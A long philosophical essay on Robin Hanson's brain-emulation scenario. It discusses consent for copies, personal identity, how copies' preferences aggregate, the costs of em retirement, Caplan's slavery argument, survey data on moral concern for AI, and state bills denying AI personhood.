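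In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accuses Alexander of finding value only in leisure and points out that the people we most admire tend to be workaholics. Alexander himself has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays, and Hanson says an em economy would want many copies of him, pretty much as he is. Hanson also expects productive ems to keep most of the human mind, because breaks improve work whether or not the worker is motivated, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex can help people form useful relationships.

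Hanson is right that a life full of work can be admirable and human. But we admire a devoted psychiatrist partly because she cares about her patients, and Alexander mainly objects to creating a worker who can no longer care about anything except the next task. Hanson replies that such workers wouldn't be the most productive, at least in the early em era. That is a forecast about output, and he says he offers no long-term assurances. If a drugged em gave injections faster than Ruth's em, the forecast would be wrong, and Hanson's reply would give no reason to object to creating it.

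Alexander's objection also applies, less strongly, to a world of ems like Ruth's. Each might be free, content and glad to exist. But if employers copied only people like her, hardly any working em would want to spend a decade growing roses or decide that it had done enough. Someone who values variety in human lives can regret this without claiming that anyone has wronged Ruth's em.

Hanson's request is still fair to make on behalf of Ruth's em. The em remembers holidays as well as shifts, so a doubter who listened to it might reasonably come to think better of its life. An edited em's praise would be much weaker evidence, because its engineers removed the wish that might have led it to disagree.

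## Whether an original can consent for its copies, and how copies' preferences add up

An employer that couldn't find anyone like Ruth and didn't want to edit its ems could ask for permission in advance. Suppose a hospital offers an extra day's pay to the nurse who wants a garden. On Sunday she agrees to let engineers copy her on Monday morning with a harmless scan. The copy will work on a virtual ward for one day at human speed, and then the hospital will end it. On Monday the nurse goes home with her pay. That evening the copy, which remembers signing the agreement, says it would rather retire to a virtual garden.

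The nurse hasn't changed her mind, so she and her copy disagree. Even if the copy is conscious and its wishes matter as much as hers, the hospital could argue that the copy must keep the promise because it is the person who signed. Or the hospital could argue that the nurse was entitled to decide for the copy, as a parent decides for a child. The first argument works only if the copy is the nurse, and the second only if it is someone else.

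### Who signed on Sunday

According to the psychological continuity view of personal identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one if enough memories, intentions and character traits link them. The copy easily passes this test, since it remembers what the nurse was thinking as she signed. But the nurse at home passes it too. If both are the person who signed, they should also be the same person as each other. Yet one is on a ward while the other is watching television, and either could die while the other lived.

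Some philosophers avoid this result by holding that continuity preserves identity only when it doesn't branch into more than one person. Applied strictly, this rule implies that the nurse stopped existing on Monday morning, when the engineers started her copy. Counting whoever has her original brain as the nurse avoids that conclusion, but it makes the copy a new person, so someone else gave the signature that the copy remembers giving.

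People who think survival requires an unbroken process would agree that the copy is new. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, contrasts building an electronic replica from a scan of a dead man's brain with gradual replacement, in which the original consciousness never stops. The nurse's copy came from a scan, so on this view it began on Monday morning.

According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Michael Cerullo of the Brain Preservation Foundation argued in 2015 that one person's identity can branch into several copies, each with the same continuity of consciousness with the original. On his view, the copy and the nurse at home both signed, so the nurse can't overrule the copy by claiming to be the real one. Koene, a memory researcher, asks whether it would then be acceptable to make many copies of a dead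 person and let them all live at once.

Derek Parfit drew a different conclusion from branching. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that psychological connection, not identity, is what matters in survival. One person can have this connection with two successors, and it can be stronger or weaker. The copy is closely connected to the nurse who signed on Sunday and shares most of her reasons, so it should take her decision seriously. A copy that had run for eighty years would have much less reason to do so.

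None of these views gives the hospital the authority it needs. If the copy is a new person, it never agreed to anything, and if it is the nurse, it agreed and later changed its mind, which people are often free to do. On Parfit's view, which of these is true matters less, but a close connection to an earlier decision doesn't oblige anyone to die to carry it out.

### Promises that bind a later self

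The hospital could reply that promises are useful because they hold after people change their minds. Human contracts do bind later selves, but within limits. If an employee walks out, a court may award the employer damages, but it won't usually order the employee back to work. A patient who has signed a consent form can withdraw on the way to the operating theatre. An advance directive lets people refuse future treatment, but it normally takes effect only when they can no longer decide for themselves, and the copy is as able to decide on Monday evening as the nurse was on Sunday.

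Military service is a closer comparison, because soldiers can't resign whenever they like and their officers may order them into danger. But soldiers accept a risk of death, while the nurse agreed to her copy's certain end.

The hospital might also compare the nurse to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would cloud his judgement. It could say that the copy's fear of ending is a leftover from evolution and that Sunday's decision was the calm one. But Ulysses had himself tied up to save his life. The copy also knows on Monday evening how it feels to be about to end, which the nurse could only guess on Sunday. She had a reason to guess optimistically, because she would be at home with the money.

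This conflict of interest also weakens the comparison with a parent. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* accepts that someone else must consent to the birth of a mindclone, a digital copy of a person's mind, because nobody can decide whether to be born. But whoever consents must have the new being's best interests in mind, and the essay suggests an ethics committee. A nurse who sells her copy's only day is a poor choice to give that consent. Even a careful committee could approve creating the copy without approving ending it.

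The hospital could not defend the agreement just by saying that the copy would have had no life without it, because the couple who killed their son to buy a boat could have said the same about him.

The copy's wish on Monday evening should therefore decide whether the hospital ends it. The agreement may still limit what else the copy can demand. The copy has no claim to the nurse's savings, and it may have to earn its garden by working more shifts.

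A right to prevent a copy from being made doesn't include a right to end it afterwards. The nurse might object that she never wanted a second version of herself out in the world, knowing all her secrets, but she could have refused to let the engineers make one. Hanson expects ems with this veto to feel a stronger ownership of their existence.

One compromise is to store the copy so that it could retire later if someone paid to run it. Keeping one file from Monday evening should cost very little, since Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. But if nobody ever restarts the file, the copy gets no more of a retirement than if it had been deleted.

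An employer could get better-informed consent by running trial copies first. Copies that start from the same saved state and have similar days would probably feel much the same way by evening. If nine out of ten wanted to continue, the nurse would know before signing that her copy would probably want to continue too. But those nine trial copies would have the same claim to continue, so the employer would have to be ready to let them retire.

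### The forgotten party

In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares ending a short-lived copy to going to a party that you know you won't remember the next day. Late in the evening, you might think you are about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember what you did. Or you might think you will carry on and simply forget the party. Hanson thinks ems would see their short-lived copies in the second way, and so would be calm about ending them.

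Suppose a drug returns the partygoer's brain overnight to its exact state when she arrived. In the morning, someone exists who remembers her life up to the party but nothing after that. Likewise, if the hospital ends the copy, the nurse still remembers the copy's life up to Monday morning but not its time on the ward. Anyone who thinks that only psychological links matter should regard the two losses as equally serious.

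However, the copy's wishes are harder for anyone else to fulfil. If the partygoer wants to see her children again, she can do so in the morning. If she decided at the party to leave her job, she will forget this but may decide it again. The copy wants to go on living and to have a garden itself. The nurse's continued life satisfies that wish only if the copy regards her life as its own.

The hospital could find out by offering the garden to the nurse instead. A copy that was content with this would be much like the partygoer, but a copy that said the nurse's garden was no use to it would not be. Anyone who thinks survival requires the same brain will see another difference, because the brain that went to the party wakes up the next morning, while the process running the copy stops.

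The comparison also works less well for copies that run longer. People can laugh about losing an evening, but they would be horrified by a drug that erased ten years and a marriage. Hanson's typical task of an hour is therefore a much easier case for him than a copy that has worked for decades.

In the Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander says that an em with a thousand other copies might feel that falling asleep for good is like delegating to another version of itself. He thinks it hardly matters whether this attitude is correct, because ems who hold it will volunteer for short tasks and outcompete those who don't. Employers would look for such ems, since Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. This selection could make objections rare, but it doesn't justify ignoring a copy that does object.

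Forgetting doesn't excuse cruelty either. Live Science asks whether it is ethical to make a digital mind suffer and die if someone can bring it back and delete the memory. If the hospital terrified the copy all day on Monday, it did something wrong, even if nobody remembers it on Tuesday.

### A thousand copies with the same wish

Suppose the hospital makes a thousand copies of the nurse, and by that evening they all want to retire. Their requests are still evidence about only one nurse, but granting all thousand might do much more good than granting one.

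In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If a thousand copies are one person, perhaps they share one wish that counts only once. This is most plausible if the copies never diverge. If a thousand computers ran the same copy through exactly the same day, it would be hard to say whether they produced a thousand experiences or one. But the hospital's copies have cared for different patients, so by evening one may be grieving while another is only tired.

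Counting all copies of a person as one would also have strange results in Hanson's scenario. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people. If those copies made up most of a population of trillions, they would together count as only about 1,000 people.

How the copies' preferences add up also depends on what they want. Each copy wants its own retirement, so giving a garden to one leaves the other 999 without one. These wishes add up, just as a thousand people with toothache need more dental care than one. But suppose all the copies want the hospital to keep its old name. One decision would satisfy them all, and on a simple desire theory it would make a thousand lives go better. The nurse could then give her opinion a thousand times as much moral weight just by copying herself, which is much harder to accept.

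Comparing the strength of different people's wishes is usually difficult. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, the standard mathematics of preference uses numbers that have meaning only within one person's choices. If a function U describes what someone would choose, so does aU + b for any positive number a and any number b. We therefore can't use these numbers to tell whether the nurse wants a garden more than her manager wants a new car. This is much less of a problem with copies that have barely diverged, because the same scale should suit all of them. If each copy's wish to retire has weight w and the wishes add up, the wishes of n copies have a combined weight of nw.

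### Fast minds and cheap lives

If ems' wishes add up, ems could have very large claims on shared resources. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, each payment might become too small for a human to live on. If the government instead spent the money where it bought the most life, nearly all of it would go to the digital minds.

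Ems might also gain from running fast. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. If the Monday copies ran at 1,000 times human speed, delaying their retirement by one clock day would make each of them wait about 2.7 subjective years. Their wish to retire need not be stronger at any moment than a slow copy's, but refusing it for a day would harm them more. A subjective hour in the garden costs about the same at any speed, though, so speed alone doesn't make their wishes cheaper to satisfy.

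Short-lived copies might have an especially strong claim to more time. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that are psychologically mature but very young, and that could live a long time but will soon end without support. If dying young is worse when a long life was possible, or unfair when others get one, these minds have a powerful claim to help. The party comparison supports almost the opposite view, that the end of such a copy is the loss of a few hours' memories.

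*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One is Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a single being that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose. The other is a large population of ems with ordinary needs, who could together have a greater claim than humans. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals but include fast reproduction among the ways to produce them.

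The difference matters because someone might refuse to sacrifice everyone to one monster but still think that a thousand tired nurses should take priority over one. The hospital's copies seem to be such a crowd. But if they are one person in a thousand places, that person gains a thousand times as much from gardens as anyone else could, and the objection is much weaker.

This doesn't mean the hospital should make more copies just so they can enjoy gardens. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". Someone who accepts it can ignore copies that nobody has made, but the hospital can't use it to ignore its copies on Monday evening, because by then they exist.

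Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which humans keep a small share of a vastly richer world. For example, they think if humans received 0.01% of its resources and super-beneficiaries received the rest, humans might do at least 90% as well by their own standards as if they kept everything.

### Votes are different

Suppose everyone at the hospital, including the ems, votes on whether to pay for the gardens. If each of them had one vote, the nurse could win by making a thousand copies of herself beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop rich people from winning elections with "voting-clones". One possible rule would make people share their vote with any copies they create. The nurse and her thousand copies would then each have 1/1,001 of a vote.

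Dividing votes among copies is easier to justify than dividing moral weight. A vote is a share in a joint decision, so its size can reasonably depend on how many people there are and how they came to have a vote, but a copy's pain doesn't become milder when engineers start another copy. Dividing moral weight would prevent people from claiming more resources by copying themselves, but it would also let an owner make mistreating an em look less serious by first making 999 more copies of it.

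It would be better to limit copying before it happens. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who can produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They expect that governments would ration births or require parents to set aside enough money for each child's needs. Governments could similarly require a hospital to set aside money for the retirement of its thousand copies before making them.

Hanson also thinks giving each em one vote would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. One em at 1,000 times human speed would then have as many votes as a thousand ems at human speed, and would cost about as much to run, so copying would be no cheaper a way to gain votes than speeding up. But people who could pay for more computing would have more votes. An em that retired from that speed to human speed would also lose 99.9% of its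 voting power, just when it had stopped earning and might most need political protection.

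## Whether the wish to retire would be granted

People might agree that the nurse's em wants its garden and that the wish matters, but still decline to pay for the computer. They might not have to pay much, because an em can make its retirement very cheap by running slowly.

### The price of a slow retirement

The cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, according to Hanson, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. Let C be the cost of running an em at human speed for a year. An em with savings W and a yearly return r can spend rW a year and keep its savings intact. That pays for a speed of

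s = rW/C

where s = 1 is human speed.

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander gives the example of an em with $10 in a bond that pays 1% a year, when a year at human speed costs $100. The interest is ten cents a year, so the em can run at s = (0.01 × 10)/100, or one thousandth of human speed, for as long as the bond keeps paying. Each subjective week takes a thousand calendar weeks, or about 19 years.

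Almost any em that earned wages could save $10 at these prices. A subjective year of computing costs the same at any speed, so a career of 100 subjective years costs $10,000. An em paid 0.1% more than its running costs could save $10 over that career, even without interest.

The drawback is that the em would get little retirement before the world changed. If the em era lasts two years, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed experiences about 17 hours of it. Alexander jokes that fast ems with nuclear weapons would probably destroy the data centre within a couple of the retiree's subjective minutes, or about a day and a half of real time.

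The em could instead spend its $10 immediately on 36 days in the garden at human speed. At 1% interest, living on the interest would take a hundred years to provide the same amount of experience. An em should therefore live on the interest only if it expects its bank, government and data centre to last more than a century.

A higher return would change this. Suppose the em's savings doubled every month, as Hanson expects the economy to do, and computing prices stayed the same. The em could spend $10 at the end of each month and still have its original $10. That comes to $120 a year, enough to run slightly faster than a person. Hanson and Caplan's disagreement about growth therefore greatly affects what an em can afford, though not what it wants.

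Slowing an em down eventually stops saving money, because its brain takes up the same amount of memory at any speed. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that once memory is the main cost, halving an em's speed saves very little. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson uses her figures for the brain's memory and computing to estimate that memory becomes the main cost at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. Alexander's retiree runs far faster than any of these speeds, so the formula works for it.

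Grace writes that at a ten-billionth of human speed, "immortality looks a lot like dying". She calculates that an em started at that speed at the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year by now. If the em economy lasted a thousand years, the em would experience about three seconds.

At Alexander's prices and Hanson's middle estimate, the memory needed to store an em would cost about a millionth of a cent a year. The nurse's em could spend all but one cent of its $10 on five weeks in the garden, and the remaining cent would pay for about a million years of storage in case somebody later wanted to run it again.

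An employer could also afford to pay for a long-serving em's retirement. A gift of $10 is a thousandth of what it costs to run the em for a century, so promising it would be profitable if it made the em even 0.2% more productive. But a short-lived copy that works for one subjective hour costs only about 1.1 cents to run, so a $10 gift would be nearly 900 times its running cost. If the employer set aside a thousandth of the copy's running cost instead, the interest would buy the copy about one second of experience every thirty years. On Hanson's highest estimate of the cost of memory, the interest wouldn't cover storage. An employer could truthfully say that it had retired all its short-lived copies, even though they would almost never run.

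### A thousand copies and one garden

Alexander also suggests that copies of the same em could pool their savings. Suppose a thousand copies of the nurse have $10 each. Together they have $10,000, which earns $100 a year at 1%, enough to keep one of them running at full human speed. They choose that one at random, and the other 999 "disappear", in Alexander's word.

Pooling leaves the total amount of retirement unchanged. Over two years, a thousand slow retirees would experience about 17 hours each, or two years in total, while a lottery winner would experience the full two years herself. But the winner's retirement would be more like the one the nurse had in mind. At human speed she could see her grandchildren, while to a retiree at a thousandth of that speed, an hour's visit would seem to last less than four seconds.

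Whether this is a good deal for a copy depends on how it feels about the others. A copy that regards the winner's life as its own has little to lose, but one that wants a garden for itself is accepting a 99.9% chance of ending, and might prefer its 17 hours. The copies could also take turns, so that none of them has to disappear. If each ran for a week at human speed and then spent 999 weeks in storage, one computer could serve them all, and each would have a week of ordinary company every 19 years.

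Alexander adds prices to Hanson's own idea of slow retirement. Hanson's summary of his chapter on retirement doesn't mention a lottery, but he expects the copies of one person to handle their finances together and many teams to end or retire as a group, so ems in his scenario could easily organise one. Hanson also writes in his book, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, that ems could be sure of "a comfortable indefinite retirement". That is plausible if returns are high or an employer is generous, but 17 hours would fall far short of it.

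### Caplan's argument for slavery

An em can use these schemes only if it can own money. Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect, and gives an argument in five steps:

1. Most people won't see ems as human, so their legal systems won't either. Human sympathy evolved mainly to help people cooperate with other people.
2. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers they will follow their own interests, and slavery will be one of their options.
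3. Apart from those barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know exactly what each worker can do.
4. Cheap copying removes that reason. An owner can start a few dozen copies, make their lives depend on their results, and then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they do worse.
5. The owners' control will last. Treating ems more kindly costs more as the em economy grows, and owners who have chosen docile ems needn't fear a rebellion.

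The third step matters most to an em that hopes to retire. In a later post, Caplan says that owners rewarded some slaves because they couldn't tell how productive those slaves might be, and that some slaves used these rewards to buy their freedom. If owners know exactly how much an em can do, they no longer need to offer it anything. Caplan, as quoted by Overcoming Bias, also thinks humans would keep all the wealth while "ems own nothing". An em with no savings has a W of zero and can't pay to run at any speed in retirement, so it would retire only if its owner chose to pay.

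Hanson's main reply to the second step is that the first scans will destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that the first people scanned must therefore either expect their ems to have decent lives or be killed against their will. He expects these volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery. People like that could bargain for good terms, including retirement.

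But the scan kills the person who made the bargain. If the employer breaks it, only the em is left to complain, and the complaint is useless if the law regards the em as equipment. One bad case could also spread quickly. Hanson admits that if the law allowed slavery and anyone enslaved even one productive em, copies of it could fill every job where slavery was profitable. Even if a thousand volunteers had excellent contracts, an employer would need only one volunteer who had signed a bad contract, or a stolen copy of one who had signed a good one.

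### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson reviewed research on slavery for Overcoming Bias to answer Caplan's economic argument. He treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which owners have combined in different ways. Under full control, the owner holds all three rights and threatens pain to make people do work they hate, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Under mixed control, which owners used more for domestic slaves and complex jobs, slaves decide many details of their work and keep some of what they earn. A worker can also owe a debt but be mostly free to choose a job and a home. Or the owner can sell the rights back to the worker or the worker's friends for a ransom.

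An em under full control could never pay for a garden. Under mixed control it could save for one, and an em in debt could retire once it had paid off the debt. Hanson expects full control to suit some em jobs, since the em world is so big, but thinks most jobs would be too complex for it. In the complex jobs, he thinks debt would give owners nearly everything they wanted from slavery, with less damage to workers' motivation.

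Hanson wrongly says that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, gives figures of at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson uses the low figure to argue that past societies never came close to enslaving everyone. That is still true, but the majority-slave society Caplan imagines has a precedent in South Carolina.

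Hanson also suggests that Southern owners may have kept slaves rather than converting them into debtors because credit markets failed, although he thinks it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen answers that historians describe well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves. Credit for buyers isn't the same as credit for slaves who wanted to buy themselves, but Hansen's evidence makes it more likely that owners kept full control because it was profitable. Whether full control over ems would be profitable for the same reason depends on how much their work would resemble picking cotton.

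Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on this history. If free ems earn barely more than they cost to run, enslaving them would bring little profit. Suppose a year's computing costs $100 and a free em earns $100.10. An owner who enslaved it would save ten cents and have to pay for guards and supervision out of that. One commenter beneath Hanson's review argues that supervision costing 0.1% of an em's running cost would use up the whole gain.

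Caplan says modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do, because free workers can threaten to quit. That is true of a surgeon whom the hospital can't easily replace, but much less so of an em on a subsistence wage whose employer can start another copy in a moment. However, Hanson says only that em wages would fall to within about a factor of four of running costs. If free ems earned $200 and half of that covered their running costs, an owner could take the other half. Slavery would therefore be most profitable in the versions of the scenario where free ems could most easily save for retirement.

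### Fear as a way to manage a nurse

Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how well frightened people work. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that, in research on motivating workers, threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical jobs. He doubts that torture would make today's most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb. According to Hanson, Caplan granted that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally produced little.

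Readers of Caplan's later post argued about the same thing. John Hare had employed a prisoner on day release who couldn't risk disagreeing with him, because even a groundless complaint would have sent the man back to jail. Hare says the man did better work when he later returned as a free employee. Another reader, Hesse Kassel, replied in effect that slaves should work at least as well as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward an employer can and can also make threats.

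Kassel is right that an owner can offer rewards, but a slave has less reason to believe in them. A slave can't sue over a broken promise, and retirement is owed when the worker is no longer useful to the owner. Ems could protect themselves a little by watching what happened to older copies in the same job. If the hospital had kept its promise to a hundred earlier copies of the nurse, the next one would have good reason to trust it. But an owner who controls everything an em sees could show it a fake garden full of contented retirees.

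In a comment on Caplan's argument, Peter McCluskey objected to its fourth step, that owners would have excellent information about what ems can do. He says this is plausible only if the work stays much the same for long periods, which would be very long for a fast em. If a human owner checks on workers once a day, an em at 1,000 times human speed works for about 2.7 subjective years between checks (McCluskey says three or four). He compares this with the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. Top managers would run faster still, and at a million times human speed they would go unsupervised for about 2,700 subjective years. He doubts that a company under close human control could compete with one that let its managers make decisions.

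An owner could appoint ems to supervise other ems. McCluskey expects em managers to sympathize with their workers for the same reasons human managers do. But Caplan points out that plantation owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an owner who found one heartless em could copy it for every ward. Hanson concedes that supervising workers and preventing their escape would be easier in the em world. McCluskey's objection is therefore good against human owners who supervise in person but weaker against owners who delegate.

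I think Hanson has the stronger argument about skilled work. A nurse who is terrified of making mistakes may hide the ones she makes, and testing a few dozen copies of her on one patient wouldn't tell the hospital how well she should do with the next. But even if he is right that most ems would be free or in debt, a free em whose pay never exceeds its running costs still couldn't retire unless someone else paid.

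### Keeping what one has saved

An em that has saved enough still needs others to respect its property throughout its retirement. Hanson's book offers some hope of this, in a passage Caplan quotes. People today don't kill the retired and take their things, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everybody relies on, and partly because they know and care about retired people. If ems and humans rely on the same system, ems may be reluctant to rob humans. The argument applies more directly to retired ems, because a working em that helped seize their savings would set a precedent for younger ems to use against it.

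This works only if working ems expect to grow old and retire. A copy that will end this afternoon has no retirement to protect, and neither do ems like Ruth's, which never intend to stop working. If employers ran mostly these kinds of ems, retirees would lose some of their natural allies.

Slow retirees would also be easy to neglect. In text he added to his book, Hanson compares them to ghosts because they are set in their ways, slow to answer and of little use as friends. He thinks it would usually be wise to ignore them. This does them no harm as long as it means leaving them alone. It would be more serious if a landlord wanted their hardware back and nobody listened to their objections.

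Caplan objects that even small risks add up when ems live through millennia in every human year. He says that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per human year is around 40%. The chance that it happens at least once in n generations is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which reaches 40% after about 102 generations. At Hanson's typical speed, one human year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years each, and the chance is about 18%. Caplan's figure requires either faster ems or shorter generations. Even 18% a year would be alarming to anyone planning a long retirement.

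The formula also assumes that every generation runs the same risk, however many earlier generations have respected property. Suppose instead that one in 200 possible em societies would seize everything in the first generation, and that the others never would. The risk in the first generation would still be 0.5%, but the total risk would not rise after that, because any society that got through the first generation would never seize property. Real societies probably fall between these two extremes. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia that trustees kept invested for two hundred years, while the Soviet government cancelled the old regime's bonds within months of taking power.

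Hanson replies that "a reasonable hope" is not a promise, and that he can say little about what happens after the em era, which lasts a year or two. Caplan (2016) reported after their debate in New York that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year, though Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. If the danger is anywhere near that, a retired em would be wise to spend its savings quickly, while it still can.

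### How people feel about copied brains

Surveys provide some evidence about the first step of Caplan's argument, that most people won't sympathise with ems. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs a survey of American attitudes called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In the first wave, in late 2021, 1,232 people rated how much moral concern they felt for various kinds of AI, with higher scores meaning more concern. Exact digital copies of human brains scored 3.33 on average, and video game characters 2.46. About 59% of respondents also supported welfare standards to protect sentient AIs.

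This counts against Caplan's prediction that people would treat ems much as they treat videogame characters, because respondents already distinguished between the two. But expressing concern in a questionnaire is easy, and no respondent had lost a job to an em or had to pay for an em's retirement.

The results also depend on who answers. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the AIMS questions from two American samples surveyed in late 2024. One was a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people, and the other was 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The Prolific sample had more experience of AI but showed less moral concern, averaging 2.51 against 2.94. Experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, since people with more exposure to AI tended to show more concern. Age, income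 and politics also explained little of it. These results are a weak basis for predicting how people would feel after living among ems for a year.

Sympathy might also lead people to prevent ems from existing, in which case there would be none to retire. In the nationally representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Some of these respondents may want to protect the machines, while others may want to protect people from them.

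If ems existed, they could plead their own case. Kenny, a reader of Caplan's later post, argued that *Twilight Zone* episodes are very weak evidence of how people would behave, and said he could cite a short story in which a human feels terrible guilt for hurting a small robot. He asked whether people would really be harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and contact their local representatives. But an owner could cut off an em's access to the outside world, which might prevent the ems most in need of sympathy from asking for it.

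### Laws that deny personhood to software

Several American states have begun to settle the legal question before any em exists. A legal person, which can be a company as well as a human, can own property, make contracts and go to court. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures that stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. An Oklahoma legislator who has filed a similar bill told the news site Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

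The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), a more detailed proposal, would bar AI from legal personhood and declare it nonsentient, "for all purposes under the laws of Ohio" in Meeker's (2025) summary, *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*. Its definition of AI, quoted in full in the online post *Ohio House Bill 469*, covers "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" if it produces its outputs by algorithms, rules "or other computational methods".

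Read literally, that definition includes an em, because an em is software that learns and solves problems, and a computer calculates everything it does. The definition would cover the nurse's em even though engineers made it by copying a human brain. Its lawyer might argue that it thinks rather than merely simulating thought. But a court could reply that anything that really thinks can also simulate thinking, and the bill would stop the em from relying on evidence that it feels.

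The lawyer might have a stronger argument under the bill's definition of a person, which begins with natural persons, the usual legal term for human beings. If the nurse survived her scan by becoming the em, then the em is a natural person who now runs on different hardware. A judge would have to accept a disputed theory of personal identity to agree, and would probably find it easier to apply the definition of AI.

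The wording of the laws in Utah and Idaho leaves slightly more room for an em to claim personhood. Fox News reports that Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise personhood in anything nonhuman, including AI, land, plants and bodies of water. Idaho's law, passed in 2022, reserves personhood for human beings. Under such laws, an em's rights would depend on whether it was human, which Hanson's and Caplan's readers already dispute. A judge might hesitate to class the nurse's em as nonhuman, but Utah's explicit mention of AI would make it hard for the em to win.

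None of these legislators was writing about emulations, and their proposals may change or fail. The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. A similar bill in Missouri, the "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act", passed one committee that February and moved to another in March, according to LegiPlex's *Missouri House Bill HB1746* (2026).

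The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, gave News From The States two reasons for it. He believes that humans are made in the image of God and that no synthetic intelligence is, however advanced. He also wants courts to blame the human responsible for any harm, and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". The second reason is a good one, but it doesn't require denying ems a retirement, because a hospital could be fully liable for its em's mistakes and still owe the em a retirement.

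*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) lists bans on owning property, marrying and leading a company among the bill's effects. The property ban would most directly hurt an em that hoped to retire. An em in Ohio couldn't own even the $10 in Alexander's example. A human friend might hold the money for it, much as people leave money for the care of a pet, but the em couldn't force a dishonest friend to hand it over.

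Such a law would also affect who agreed to a scan. If the nurse died in the scanner in Ohio, her house would go to her heirs, and her em would wake up with nothing, on somebody else's computer. The well-paid volunteers Hanson expects would probably go elsewhere, and a state that wanted their ems' labour would have a reason to offer the ems rights. But an employer who found one volunteer willing to accept Ohio's terms would have no reason to offer rights, because that volunteer's copies could do all the work.
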